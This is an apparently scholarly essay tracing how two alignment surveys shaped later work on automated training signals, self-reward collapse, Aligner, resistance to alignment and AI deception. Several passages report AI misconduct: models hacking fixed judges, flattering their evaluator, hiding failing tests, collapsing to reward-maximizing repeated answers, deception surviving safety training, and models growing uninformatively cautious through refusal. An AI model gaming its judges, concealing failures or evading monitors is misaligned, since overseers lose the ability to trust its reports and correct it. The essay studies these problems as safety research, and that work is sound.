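In the footnote that equates alignment with post-training, Cao and colleagues also say they expect the model to become steadily more helpful, and therefore better at helping with alignment. A more helpful model would write better training data and critiques, which would make the next model even more helpful.

The footnote's definition leaves out the possibility that a model becomes more helpful and less trustworthy at the same time. Suppose a model learns to write better code, give better feedback on code, and hide the tests that its code fails. The first two changes would count as progress under the definition, but it does not cover the third. It also does not address whether the model pursues the intended goal or only something that earned the same rewards in training. Cao and colleagues warn that self-play could produce more deceptive and persuasive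 agents, but they treat this as a side effect that developers should monitor and limit.

Cao and colleagues' own evidence also casts some doubt on the loop, because the training that is supposed to produce a better judge can make it less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Cao and colleagues say that a model can judge answers well only if its confidence tracks correctness. Pretrained models can be well calibrated when prompted suitably, but training for helpfulness tends to worsen their calibration, partly by replacing some unlikely wrong answers with refusals and partly by making the model overconfident in its likely answers.

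### Four sources of training signals

The survey sorts methods by where their training signals come from. Cao and colleagues use the heading "inductive bias" for methods in which a model improves using only its own outputs and some assumption about them. One example is Self-Improve, a 2023 method in which a model answers each question many times, reasoning step by step. The most common final answer becomes the label, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to it. The method relies on the assumption that answers the model gives often are more likely to be right.

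Behavior imitation means training one model to copy another, usually a stronger one. The UltraFeedback dataset contains models' answers to a wide range of instructions, with scores and comments from GPT-4. A separate team then trained a small model, Zephyr, directly on the resulting preferences. This saves a great deal of human annotation, but the teacher limits what the student can learn. The strongest model has no stronger teacher, so Cao and colleagues consider weaker ones.

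In model feedback, another model scores, checks or comments on the target model's outputs. Examples include the reward model in ordinary RLHF and process verifiers, which check each step of a mathematical solution. Labelling steps by hand is slow, so some teams take a partial solution, have a model finish it many times, and count how many attempts reach the known answer. If six out of eight attempts succeed when continuing from step three but only one out of eight from step four, step four probably contains a mistake. Someone still has to supply the final answers.

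Environment feedback comes from whatever the model acts on, such as a software tool, a simulated society or a robot's surroundings. In CodeRL, a model writes programs and unit tests check them. The test results train a critic, which guides the model's further reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues also count public opinion as environment feedback, such as the views on a model's principles that an Anthropic project collected through questionnaires.

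This arrangement helps readers find a method to try, but it is less useful for judging which signals will stay correct when no person can check them. For example, a unit test and a simulated conversation between chatbots both count as environment feedback, although only the test can show that a program fails.

### The five inductive biases

Cao and colleagues consider inductive bias one of the most promising directions because it needs no new labels and might let models go beyond what people know. They describe five assumptions that such methods rely on. The methods share much the same procedure. As in the amplification cycle, but without a person involved, the model uses extra computation to find a better answer than it would give right away, and then trains to give that answer directly.

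Self-Improve is based on the assumption that a model's uncertainty shows how good its answers are, whether researchers measure uncertainty by an answer's probability or by how often the model repeats the answer.

Another assumption is that models can judge, critique and refine their own work. In a 2024 method by Yuan and colleagues, a model answers instructions and then uses a prompt to score its own answers on a five-point scale. The model is then trained to prefer its higher-scoring answers, and the improved model repeats the process.

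Models can also learn in context, picking up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters. Context distillation makes the effect permanent. The developer puts instructions or examples in the prompt, collects the model's answers, and then trains the model to give those answers without the instructions or examples. The developers of the model Dromedary did this with 16 hand-written rules. Researchers don't fully understand how in-context learning works, so Cao and colleagues warn that distilling its results may amplify biases and errors.

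The remaining two assumptions concern groups of models. The first, task decomposition, is that copies of a model can solve a hard problem by dividing it up and combining their answers. The second, self-play, is that a model can improve by competing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did at Go.

### Where the older proposals end up

Cao and colleagues place amplification under task decomposition. They acknowledge that people supervised the splitting of tasks in the original proposal, but think the process could probably start with little human oversight, since models can already judge answers and learn from examples. They cite a 2023 study by Zhang and Parkes, in which a model worked out sums of large numbers step by step and then trained to give the totals directly. Addition is a very favorable case because the same way of splitting the problem works every time, so the study provides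 little evidence about whether a model can divide up a research question.

A person's direction of amplification was the reason to expect the result to reflect human intentions. Without that direction, amplification may still make a model more capable, but a developer would need another reason to think the model was aligned.

Cao and colleagues list three assumptions that amplification depends on: dividing a problem is not the hardest part of solving it, errors do not accumulate, and the pieces can be worked on in parallel. They consider the last a minor issue because models run so fast. Their example of a task that might benefit is peer-reviewing their own survey, which can take people months. They think the assumptions are hard to prove or disprove and call for more experiments. *AI Alignment* raises much the same concerns about errors and delegation, so the surveys disagree more about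 whether decomposition needs a person than about whether it works.

Cao and colleagues classify debate as a form of self-play, alongside methods in which one model generates answers and another tries to tell good ones from bad ones. They compare debate to Go, where even experts may struggle to say who is winning in the middle of a game, but a non-expert can tell near the end. As with amplification, the comparison makes the method look better than it is, because a debate, unlike a game of Go, is decided only by the judge's opinion.

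The survey then groups other contests under debate, including haggling over the price of a balloon and a word game in which one player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. Training on the word game also improved the models' general reasoning, which is useful but doesn't help anyone supervise a model. A group that took up debate after reading this part of the survey might reasonably have worked on training games and never studied judges.

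The CAS survey never mentions recursive reward modeling or cites the 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues. Cao and colleagues cover reward models and mention CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticizes code, but leave out the recursive step that would connect the two. Later Chinese work on recursive reward modeling must therefore have got the idea elsewhere.

The surveys differ most clearly on weak-to-strong generalization. *AI Alignment* presents it as something to try when scalable oversight can't provide a signal. Cao and colleagues call it one of the most promising directions for automated scalable oversight, and they describe amplification as an earlier version of it in which people are the weak supervisors.

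*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which reported the original experiment, supports the narrower usage. It contrasts its approach with improving human supervision, although it adds that its setup can be used to compare the two. A later overview, *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024), sorts proposals for scalable oversight into decomposition, AI feedback guided by human principles, and debate. But the broader usage had also appeared three months before the CAS survey, in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), which presents training with human supervision only on easy tasks as an approach to scalable oversight. A Chinese paper that uses the term broadly may therefore have taken it from either the CAS survey or *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*.

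### Three open questions

Cao and colleagues end their review with three questions. The first is what alignment changes in a model. On one view, pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and alignment teaches it how to present that knowledge. Several teams got good results by training on very few instructions. Another team compared models before and after alignment and found that alignment mainly shifted the probabilities of words that affect style. Some of the survey's authors found that training on facts that conflicted with a model's existing knowledge brought little benefit and sometimes did harm.

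Training on material from a specialist field can improve a model's performance in that field, which suggests that alignment may do more than bring out what a model already knows. The survey also notes that most of the evidence comes from traditional language tasks and general conversation, and leaves open what happens in coding and mathematics. If alignment only brings out existing knowledge, a crude automated signal might be enough, but no automated signal would take the model much further.

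Studies offer different explanations for why self-feedback works. Some find that models have knowledge they can use to check an answer but not to produce one, and others suggest that judging is a by-product of learning to follow instructions. But a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues found that models sometimes did worse on reasoning tasks after correcting themselves. Models acting as judges also favor longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they wrote themselves. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes that few researchers have tried to reduce this last bias, called self-preference.

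*Mind the Gap* (2024) gives the question a more exact form. Its generation-verification gap is the improvement that results from weighting a model's answers by a verifier's scores. Suppose a model gets 60% of problems right, and as its own verifier it accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.54}{0.66} \approx 82\%$$

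so the gap is 22 percentage points, and training on the accepted answers should help. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero however confident it was. The gap also shrinks as the model improves. At 99% accuracy it can't exceed one point, and the remaining mistakes are probably subtle.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) suggests that models can be better at checking answers than producing them because finding a good answer can take much more computation than checking one. That explains why self-feedback is possible, but a particular model may still be a poor checker. Cao and colleagues point out that self-refinement helps only if the model corrects more answers than it spoils. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that small models frequently spoiled right answers over several rounds of feedback,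 while models with about 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with correct answers. Size isn't the whole explanation, since other studies have reported gains in models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters.

Weak-to-strong generalization is usually thought feasible because large pretrained models generalize well. Cao and colleagues cite models that turn a few written principles into suitable behavior, outperform the weaker models that labelled their data, or do well on hard tasks after training on easy ones. These results are good evidence that the effect exists, but they do little to explain why it happens. The survey concedes that weak models may be poor teachers on complex tasks, and that most methods assume the weak model is already well aligned.

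One limit of automated training signals has since become clearer. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* tested a model with 4 billion parameters on puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and the others always lie. The model taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three people. But without being given correct answers, it could not produce the training signals it needed to solve puzzles with six to eight people.

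### What happens when models reward themselves

The best argument for the CAS survey's approach is that it leads to methods people can test. Many groups have now tested whether a model can learn from its own majority vote, which takes some mathematics problems and a few days of computing, whereas a debate experiment with human judges may need hundreds of participants.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model by having it answer each problem 32 times and rewarding the answers that agreed with the majority. The paper used three sets of training problems and tested the model on separate competition problems. With two of the sets, its peak performance was about the same as that of a model trained on correct answers. With the third and largest set, it peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the final performance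 of a model trained on correct answers. Then its accuracy collapsed while its reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and then gave almost the same final answer to every problem, which maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why self-generated rewards behave like this. Suppose the majority answer currently has probability $p$, and training fully exploits the reward before the next vote. The answer's new probability is

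$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real training moves only part of the way each time but in the same direction. The formula doesn't contain any term for whether the answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, that rewarding the majority answer drives a model toward its most likely answer even if that answer is wrong.

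The experiments mostly fit this account. When He and colleagues rewarded a small model for confidence on 25 separate problems, training strengthened its initial preference in 22 cases, changed a wrong answer to a right one in two, and changed a right answer to a wrong one in one. They also compared five self-generated rewards on a larger set of problems. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer produced very short answers, and two rewards for low uncertainty produced repetitive ones. Nearly all the settings eventually led to a decline, and the most stable one lasted only about 1,000 steps.

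The number of training problems mattered more than one would expect from the formula. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In another run, the majority answer was wrong for nearly all of 32 problems, yet the model still improved on other competition problems. So learning wrong answers can't be the whole reason for the collapse.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the problems pull one another toward a common answer. In Ding's simplified model, a parameter that affects only one of $N$ problems gets $1/N$ of the training signal, while a parameter that affects them all, such as a bias toward a particular answer, gets the signal from every problem. A problem resists the shared bias once the model is confident of its answer. With more problems, each takes longer to reach that point, so the bias has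 more time to grow. Collapse begins at roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random bias, $\lambda$ is how strongly the problems share the parameter, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. If $\lambda$ doubles, the threshold falls to about a quarter.

In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is fairly strong evidence for the mechanism, at least in that network. Developers can't yet use the theory to work out how many problems are safe. Its predictions ranked the network's training runs by risk, but they were right no more often than Ding would have been by predicting collapse every time.

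Self-training also works better for models that are already capable. In tests by He and colleagues, a model that had already received further training stayed stable, while its base version soon collapsed. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) likewise concludes that a model's prior reasoning ability largely determines whether such training succeeds.

### Can outside checks prevent the collapse?

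Some remedies still use only the model's own outputs. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes comparing answers to differently worded versions of a question and keeping the source of the reward separate from the model being trained. This reduces collapse, but the comparison won't reveal a mistake that the model makes under every wording.

Other remedies bring in outside information. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make its evaluator approve wrong solutions, much as the Gemini model did with its judge. Training became stable when just 1% of the prompts came with correct answers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to predict how an environment will respond. One model praised its own output to the judge, so the paper based part of the reward on fixed rules that praise couldn't affect.

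Cao and colleagues warned that a generator can learn to exploit a judge that stays almost unchanged while the generator trains. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) supports this warning. In its experiments, hacking appeared when the reward model stayed fixed and fell substantially when the reward model trained along with the generator. Adding real data to the reward model's training raised accuracy above the level reached with self-generated data alone.

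The quality of the training problems can matter as much as the quality of the reward. In some self-play methods, one model invents problems and another solves them. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that whether training collapses depends on how much bad data gets past the filter that selects problems.

He and colleagues conclude that outside checks are the more promising route, because a compiler or a proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. They also tested an approach in between on a number puzzle, in which the model combined given numbers to reach a target and then checked its own work. The reward became less accurate after about 200 steps, as the model tried to exploit its checker, but it recovered and the model kept improving. A version trained to follow instructions did better and worked with both checking prompts they tried, while the base version worked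 with only one. This somewhat supports the idea that helpfulness training improves self-judgement, though simple arithmetic is among the easiest things to check.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training at its peak, but finding the peak requires a small set of problems with known answers. Using correct answers for 1% of prompts raises the same difficulty. A developer can easily supply these answers for school mathematics, but perhaps not for work that no person can judge. For such work, the developer still needs a form of scalable oversight to check the automated signal.

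### Handing over the research

At the end of the survey, Cao and colleagues describe a hopeful future in which models improve their own safety by doing alignment research. They cite an OpenAI plan to build an AI alignment researcher, under which people would evaluate research proposals instead of producing them. The plan relies on the familiar assumption that evaluation is easier than production.

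*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this could go badly even if the models aren't trying to sabotage the work. Much alignment research involves questions without clear criteria, on which people's judgement is systematically unreliable, such as what a test on a weak model implies about a stronger one. If developers train research models to produce work that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing. Later experiments would expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment they might come to light only after the developer had deployed a dangerous system.

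Combining results is also a problem because their errors may be related. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 1 in 10 if they all rest on the same faulty assumption. AI researchers that share training data and parameters are especially likely to share assumptions, and the written results might look the same in either case. Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who led the 2018 debate paper, think that recursive reward modeling and debate may not be enough because neither has a good way to combine evidence whose errors are related.

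## What the Peking University authors did next

Jiaming Ji, Tianyi Qiu and Boyuan Chen, who share first authorship of *AI Alignment*, have kept publishing with Yaodong Yang, its corresponding author. If the survey changed anyone's research, it should have changed theirs, since they had to read the work on amplification, recursive reward modeling (RRM) and debate closely enough to explain it. But their later papers could match the survey simply because they were already interested in the same topics, so those papers have to be compared with their work from before the survey.

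### Before the survey

In 2023 the group built BeaverTails, a dataset for which annotators judged separately whether language models' answers were helpful and whether they were harmless. Separate labels are useful because an answer can be both helpful and harmful, such as a clear, complete answer to a question about making poison. The dataset contains 333,963 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels and 361,903 expert comparisons, and its test questions cover 14 kinds of harm.

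Safe RLHF, from the same year, uses this separation in training. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a second model, called the cost model, scores harm. Training then looks for the model $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

where $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost and $d$ is the most harm the developer will accept on average. In practice, the algorithm maximizes $R - \lambda C$ and adjusts $\lambda$ along the way. While the answers are too harmful, $\lambda$ rises and safety counts for more. Once they are within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more again.

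Both projects rely on annotators to recognize harmful answers, which people can usually do in ordinary conversation. So neither addresses the harder version of scalable oversight, in which people cannot judge the work. The revised survey discusses Safe RLHF in its coverage of ordinary RLHF.

### Aligner and the link to amplification

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, moved closer to the survey's subject. They posted the first version in February 2024, about three months after the survey. Instead of retraining a chatbot, they trained a small separate model to rewrite its answers. They collected about 27,000 questions, generated answers with several open models, and got corrections from GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators, who all followed a set of written principles. The small model, $\mu$, sees a question $x$ and an original answer $y_o$ and learns to produce the corrected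 answer $y_c$ by minimizing

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)\right]$$

The small model is trained by ordinary imitation of the corrections. The idea is that correcting an answer is easier than writing a good one from scratch, so a small model can do it. The survey similarly assumes that evaluation is easier than production, but a corrector has to fix a fault as well as notice it.

An Aligner with 7 billion parameters improved the answers of 11 models on average. For GPT-4, Ji and colleagues report gains of 17.5% in helpfulness and 26.9% in harmlessness. These figures are net win rates, meaning the share of comparisons that the corrected answer won minus the share that it lost. On one set of about 700 questions, the evaluators found the corrected answer safer 186 times, less safe 6 times and equally safe 507 times, so the gain is

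$$\frac{186 - 6}{186 + 6 + 507} \approx 25.8\%$$

The correction made no difference to safety in nearly three out of four cases. When GPT-4 criticized and revised its own answers, it gained 26.6% in helpfulness, which was more than with the Aligner, and 15.3% in harmlessness, which was less.

A further experiment connects the work to amplification by using the Aligner's corrections to train larger models. An appendix to the first version of the paper describes the Aligner as the amplifier, because it improves an answer, and fine-tuning as the distillation step. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on corrections from a 13-billion-parameter Aligner gained 8.2% in helpfulness and 61.6% in harmlessness.

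The results depended heavily on the training method. One 7-billion-parameter model gained 14.0% in helpfulness when trained to imitate the corrections. Trained on the same data with RLHF, it lost 38.9%. It lost 51.3% with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Harmlessness improved in every case. Ji and colleagues think the models that lost helpfulness had become cautious and gave less informative answers, and they point out that a model can easily become safer by refusing.

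They call the result weak-to-strong generalization, but their weak supervisor, the Aligner, had learned much about good answers from two stronger models, GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can pass on a strong model's judgement using little compute, but it provides little evidence about what happens when there is no stronger model to learn from, which is the concern with superhuman systems. GPT-4 also helped evaluate the answers, although annotators checked its verdicts. The questions covered topics such as dangerous or illegal requests, where people can usually tell a good answer from a bad one.

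So Aligner is scalable oversight mainly in the older sense of saving effort. The paper emphasizes these savings, estimating that training a 70-billion-parameter model with RLHF takes 30.7 times the resources of training a 7-billion-parameter Aligner, or 22.5 times in a later version.

In the first version, Ji and colleagues cite their own survey for the remark that alignment has recently attracted attention, but don't credit it with the idea. They say they took inspiration from scalable oversight, citing the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues and Bowman's 2022 experiment. For weak-to-strong generalization, they cite OpenAI's announcement of its superalignment project and the experiment by Burns and colleagues, which had come out two months earlier.

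The later version cites the survey on the problem of supervising advanced AI, alongside OpenAI's announcement and the 2016 paper. But oversight is less prominent in that version. The subtitle changed from "Efficient Alignment through Weak-to-Strong Correction" to "Efficient Alignment by Learning to Correct", and the weak-to-strong experiments moved from the main text to an appendix. If the survey had set the project's direction, oversight would probably have remained at least as prominent as before. Perhaps reviewers preferred the efficiency results.

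Some of the influence probably ran the other way. The group's own framework that the revised survey cites under weak-to-strong generalization is probably Aligner.

### How close the group came to a full loop

In a full amplification or RRM loop, people work with a helper from the previous round. The later version of *Aligner* includes a three-round experiment that addresses a problem with repeated RLHF. Developers train the reward model on comparisons of certain answers, but as the main model changes, its answers look less like those, and the reward model's scores become unreliable. An Aligner can produce fresh comparisons by correcting the current model's answers and treating each correction as the preferred one. When Ji and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model, its answers became safer, and its helpfulness rose in every round. With the usual method, the model became more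 helpful but remained unsafe.

This is the closest any of the group's papers discussed here comes to a loop, and it addresses one of the main concerns in the survey, the accumulation of errors. But the group trained each new Aligner on another batch of an existing preference dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, rather than getting the helper from the previous round. That dataset continues the work that began with BeaverTails. The improvement therefore comes from the preference data and should stop when there is nothing more to learn from it. Amplification is meant to go beyond its original data, because the helpers improve each round.

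No person works with the model inside this cycle either. The experiment would have resembled RRM if people had used the first-round model to help them judge the second-round model's answers, and the group had trained the next Aligner on those judgements. Cao and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences also removed the person from amplification, so the two teams' versions are rather similar even though their surveys describe amplification differently.

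*Stream Aligner* (2025) continues the work by correcting one sentence at a time. The small model receives the question, the answer so far and the larger model's next sentence, which it either copies or rewrites. Catching a mistake in the second line of a calculation helps because everything after it may depend on that line. The larger model can also continue from the corrected text, so it may do more of the work itself. *Stream Aligner* presents this as bringing out knowledge that the larger model already has, which is also the hope behind weak-to-strong generalization. However, the correction is repeated within a single answer, not over successive generations of models.

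The survey's section on amplification calls developing methods that preserve alignment a crucial direction for research, but none of these papers takes up that more ambitious goal. People find it very hard to split useful tasks into pieces that they can delegate, as researchers elsewhere had also found, and this is a more likely reason than a lack of human labour. Labour can't be the whole explanation, because the group employed 28 full-time annotators for Aligner. Developing a method that improves 11 existing chatbots is also a much safer project for a university group, especially one whose lead authors were students.

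### Language Models Resist Alignment

By June 2024 the group had turned to a different question, whether alignment lasts after further training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) start from earlier findings that a small amount of further training can make a safe model unsafe, sometimes even when the training data is harmless. They propose that models are elastic, meaning models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining.

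Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, so worse compression of a dataset means that the model fits it less well. Suppose $D_1$ is the large pretraining dataset, $D_2$ is the much smaller alignment dataset, and somebody adds a little new data $D_3$. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$ is the relative amount of new data, then

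$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

The $\Theta$ means the two sides grow in proportion, up to a constant factor. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, new data damages the model's fit to the alignment examples on the order of 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining examples. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

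The theorem depends on strong assumptions. One is that the datasets are unrelated to each other and follow a particular statistical distribution, which is the main theoretical limitation stated in the paper. Another is that the model compresses all the data together, whereas developers train on one dataset after another, and the order could matter.

In the first set of experiments, the group fine-tuned a model on a dataset and saved copies at three points during training. They then trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers, and the other way round. The later copy learned the earlier copy's answers with a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, while the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. The consistency is impressive, but it could also arise if copies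 with less fine-tuning write answers that are easier to predict, since any model would then learn them with a lower loss.

The second set of experiments is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behavior and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of bad behavior. Good behavior meant writing positive film reviews in one task and giving safe answers in the other. Models trained on more good examples scored better at first, but they declined faster after a little training on bad ones and ended up worse. The initial drop was steeper for larger models, among sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also steeper for a small model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text) than for versions of it pretrained on 2 or 2.5 trillion. These are small models by current standards, and the group didn't follow any model through the whole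 of pretraining and alignment.

The paper has little to do with scalable oversight as the survey defines it, because it concerns how long the effects of good training last rather than how to get a good training signal. But amplification trains a model again in every round. If new training tends to undo earlier alignment, a developer would need to restore that alignment after each round, and errors could build up even if the supervision in each round were good.

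Ji and colleagues cite the survey only in a sentence about the purpose of alignment, but they used the 2023 projects in the research itself. They took the safety examples from BeaverTails and scored the results with the cost model from Safe RLHF.

### Moral progress, richer feedback and deception

Qiu led *ProgressGym*, also from June 2024, which is the most unusual of the later projects. It starts from the worry that AI systems influence what people believe, so systems trained on today's values could make today's moral mistakes permanent. If someone had trained a chatbot with RLHF in 1750, many annotators would have approved of answers that defended slavery, and a more accurate reward model would have reproduced their views more faithfully.

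*ProgressGym* provides 18 language models that represent different periods, along with text from nine centuries. It sets three tasks for alignment methods: keeping up with values as they change, predicting how they will change next, and handling the feedback that arises when people and an AI system influence each other. It also supplies simple methods as a starting point and a public leaderboard for better ones.

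Nine centuries provide a lot of text but only eight steps from one century to the next, so it would be easy to find a pattern that happens to fit. An algorithm that predicts how values change also doesn't show whether a change is an improvement. Somebody has to judge that, presumably by present-day values.

This is a kind of supervision problem, because the people giving the feedback may be wrong and unable to notice. But the methods in the survey's oversight section don't obviously help. Splitting a moral question into parts, or having two models debate it, may not reveal a mistake that the judge and both debaters share.

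In December, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) returned to collecting data with *Align Anything*, assembling a dataset of 200,000 items that covers text, images, audio and video. They argued that a choice between two outputs reveals too little about what people want, so they had annotators give feedback in words as well as choices and trained models to learn from both. If someone asks for a picture of a quiet street and gets two crowded ones, choosing the less bad picture doesn't record that there are too many people, which an annotator can explain in a comment.

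The revised survey makes the same criticism of simple choices and calls the problem a key challenge in scalable oversight. In its example, which is harder than the street example, a model writes a false but convincing mathematical proof and the evaluator approves it. Comments help if the evaluator has noticed something odd that a choice can't express, but if the proof has fooled the evaluator completely, the comment will be wrong too. *Align Anything* therefore addresses feedback that contains too little information, but not the case in which the evaluator is mistaken.

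The project may also have had a commercial motive. Its author list includes people from Huawei, the AI company Baichuan, and Alibaba's shopping business, as well as Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Such companies have obvious uses for models that handle pictures and video, and would have wanted this kind of data whether or not the survey existed.

The group's most recent large project is another survey, *AI Deception* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the risks of deceptive AI systems, how deception develops and how to control it. The collaboration behind the 2023 survey evidently lasted, since at least ten of its authors also worked on this one, including Ji, Chen, Yaodong Yang and two people from Concordia AI, Yawen Duan and Brian Tse. An eleventh, Tianyi Qiu, is listed as Alex Qiu, with affiliations at Peking University and Anthropic.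 New co-authors include Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua, Philip Torr and Robert Trager at Oxford, and staff of the Safe AI Forum.

The group's 2025 work on debate with images is also about deception. Several models argue over whether another model has answered deceptively about a picture, and they must support their claims with evidence from the picture. That requirement resembles the setup of the 2018 pixel experiment by Irving and colleagues.

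Unlike the discussion format, this method does supervise another system. But the group uses debate as a monitor to catch deception after the fact, not to train the debaters. A monitor is useful without that training, though a model later trained against it might learn to evade it, as models did with the fixed judges in earlier experiments.

### Which part of the survey fits the later work

The revised survey ends with a list of key challenges and future directions. The table compares its entries with the section on scalable oversight.

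| Later work | Closest match in the closing list | Closest match in the oversight section |
|---|---|---|
| *Aligner*, February 2024 | None in particular | Amplification and weak-to-strong generalization |
| *Language Models Resist Alignment*, June 2024 | Bad behavior that survives alignment training, loosely | None |
| *ProgressGym*, June 2024 | Moral progress | None |
| *Align Anything*, December 2024 | Feedback richer than a choice between two answers | Mixed human and AI feedback, loosely |
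| *AI Deception*, November 2025 | Tools to detect deceptive systems | Deception as a reason for oversight |
| Debate with images, 2025 | Tools to detect deceptive systems | Debate |

The survey's closing list has a close match for all the later work except Aligner and the paper on resistance to alignment, whereas the oversight section closely matches only Aligner and the work on debate with images. The best match for the resistance paper is a question at the end of the survey's discussion of RLHF, about how a model can stay safe after further fine-tuning.

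But the dates make most of these matches less impressive. The first version of *AI Alignment*, from October 2023, has a much vaguer ending. It recommends exploring new challenges with an open mind, thinking about both present and future systems, doing policy-relevant research, and paying attention to society and moral values. ProgressGym fits the last recommendation, but so would many other papers, and almost any alignment project would fit the first.

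The specific entries on richer feedback, deception and moral progress are later additions. That part of the survey cites a paper from April 2024, so the authors can't have finished it before then. The question about fine-tuning also cites work from that month. The papers on moral progress and on resistance to alignment came out in June, and projects of that size usually take more than two months, so the authors were almost certainly already working on both when they wrote that the subjects needed attention. The list could have guided Align Anything and the work on deception, which came later.

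The oversight section can more fairly be called a forecast, because its five main approaches were already in the October 2023 version, before any of the later papers. It was not a very accurate forecast. The group used a modified form of amplification in early 2024 and a form of debate in 2025, but recursive reward modeling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning don't appear in any of this later work.

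### Did the survey guide the group or record its plans?

The main evidence that the survey guided the group is how much its later work differs from its 2023 projects. BeaverTails and Safe RLHF are about harmful answers that people can recognize. A few months after the survey, the same people described a correction method in terms of scalable oversight and amplification, and they later studied resistance to training, moral change and deception. Most of this would have been hard to predict from the 2023 projects alone. Ji and Chen were also students at the time, and spending a few months reading a whole field probably changes a student more than a professor with an established program. Citations wouldn't necessarily show this effect.

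There is more specific evidence that the survey recorded existing plans. The entries that best match the later papers were written late, and those papers give other reasons for their questions. Aligner responded to OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalization, and the resistance paper responded to studies in which fine-tuning had undone safety training. The revised survey's discussion of deception relies on a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which found that deceptive behavior could survive the usual alignment training. The survey and the later papers responded to the same events, so they would agree to some extent even if neither had influenced the other.

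The group kept using its own safety data, models and annotators, and Aligner and Align Anything both came with large new collections of human feedback. The influence of BeaverTails on how the group did its research is easier to see than the survey's influence on what the group studied.

Judging by the 2024 papers, the second reading is more likely for the choice of individual projects. The first is more plausible for the later work on deception, because the timing fits and many of the same people wrote a second survey. But several laboratories had reported deceptive behavior in the meantime, so the group might have taken up the subject anyway.

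ProgressGym would be the best test of whether the survey set the agenda, because hardly anyone else was working on moral progress and no major result or model release was pushing researchers toward it. But the survey's specific call for algorithms that learn from the history of moral change appears only in the revised version, not the October 2023 one, and Qiu helped to write both the survey and ProgressGym, so ProgressGym is not good evidence of the survey's influence.

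## What the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba authors did next

*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* mainly examined which automated signals could replace human preferences, and its team's later work stayed closer to the survey than the Peking University group's did. Over the next year or so, team members published a method for generating such signals, a second research agenda for the field, two ways to train critics, and an experiment on human oversight. Keming Lu and Bowen Yu also worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, which gave the survey's ideas a direct route into commercial training.

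### A method that uses the survey's categories

*Self-Steering Optimization* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) took up the survey's program most directly. Eight of its ten authors had co-written the survey. The paper adopts the term "automated alignment" and cites Cao and colleagues for the four sources of training signals. It argues that researchers had found many ways to generate preference data but had paid too little attention to its quality.

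In a good pair of answers, the preferred one really is better, and the other is one the model might plausibly have written. If a developer tells a polite chatbot to be rude and then trains it not to give the resulting answer, the chatbot learns very little, because it would hardly ever have given that answer anyway.

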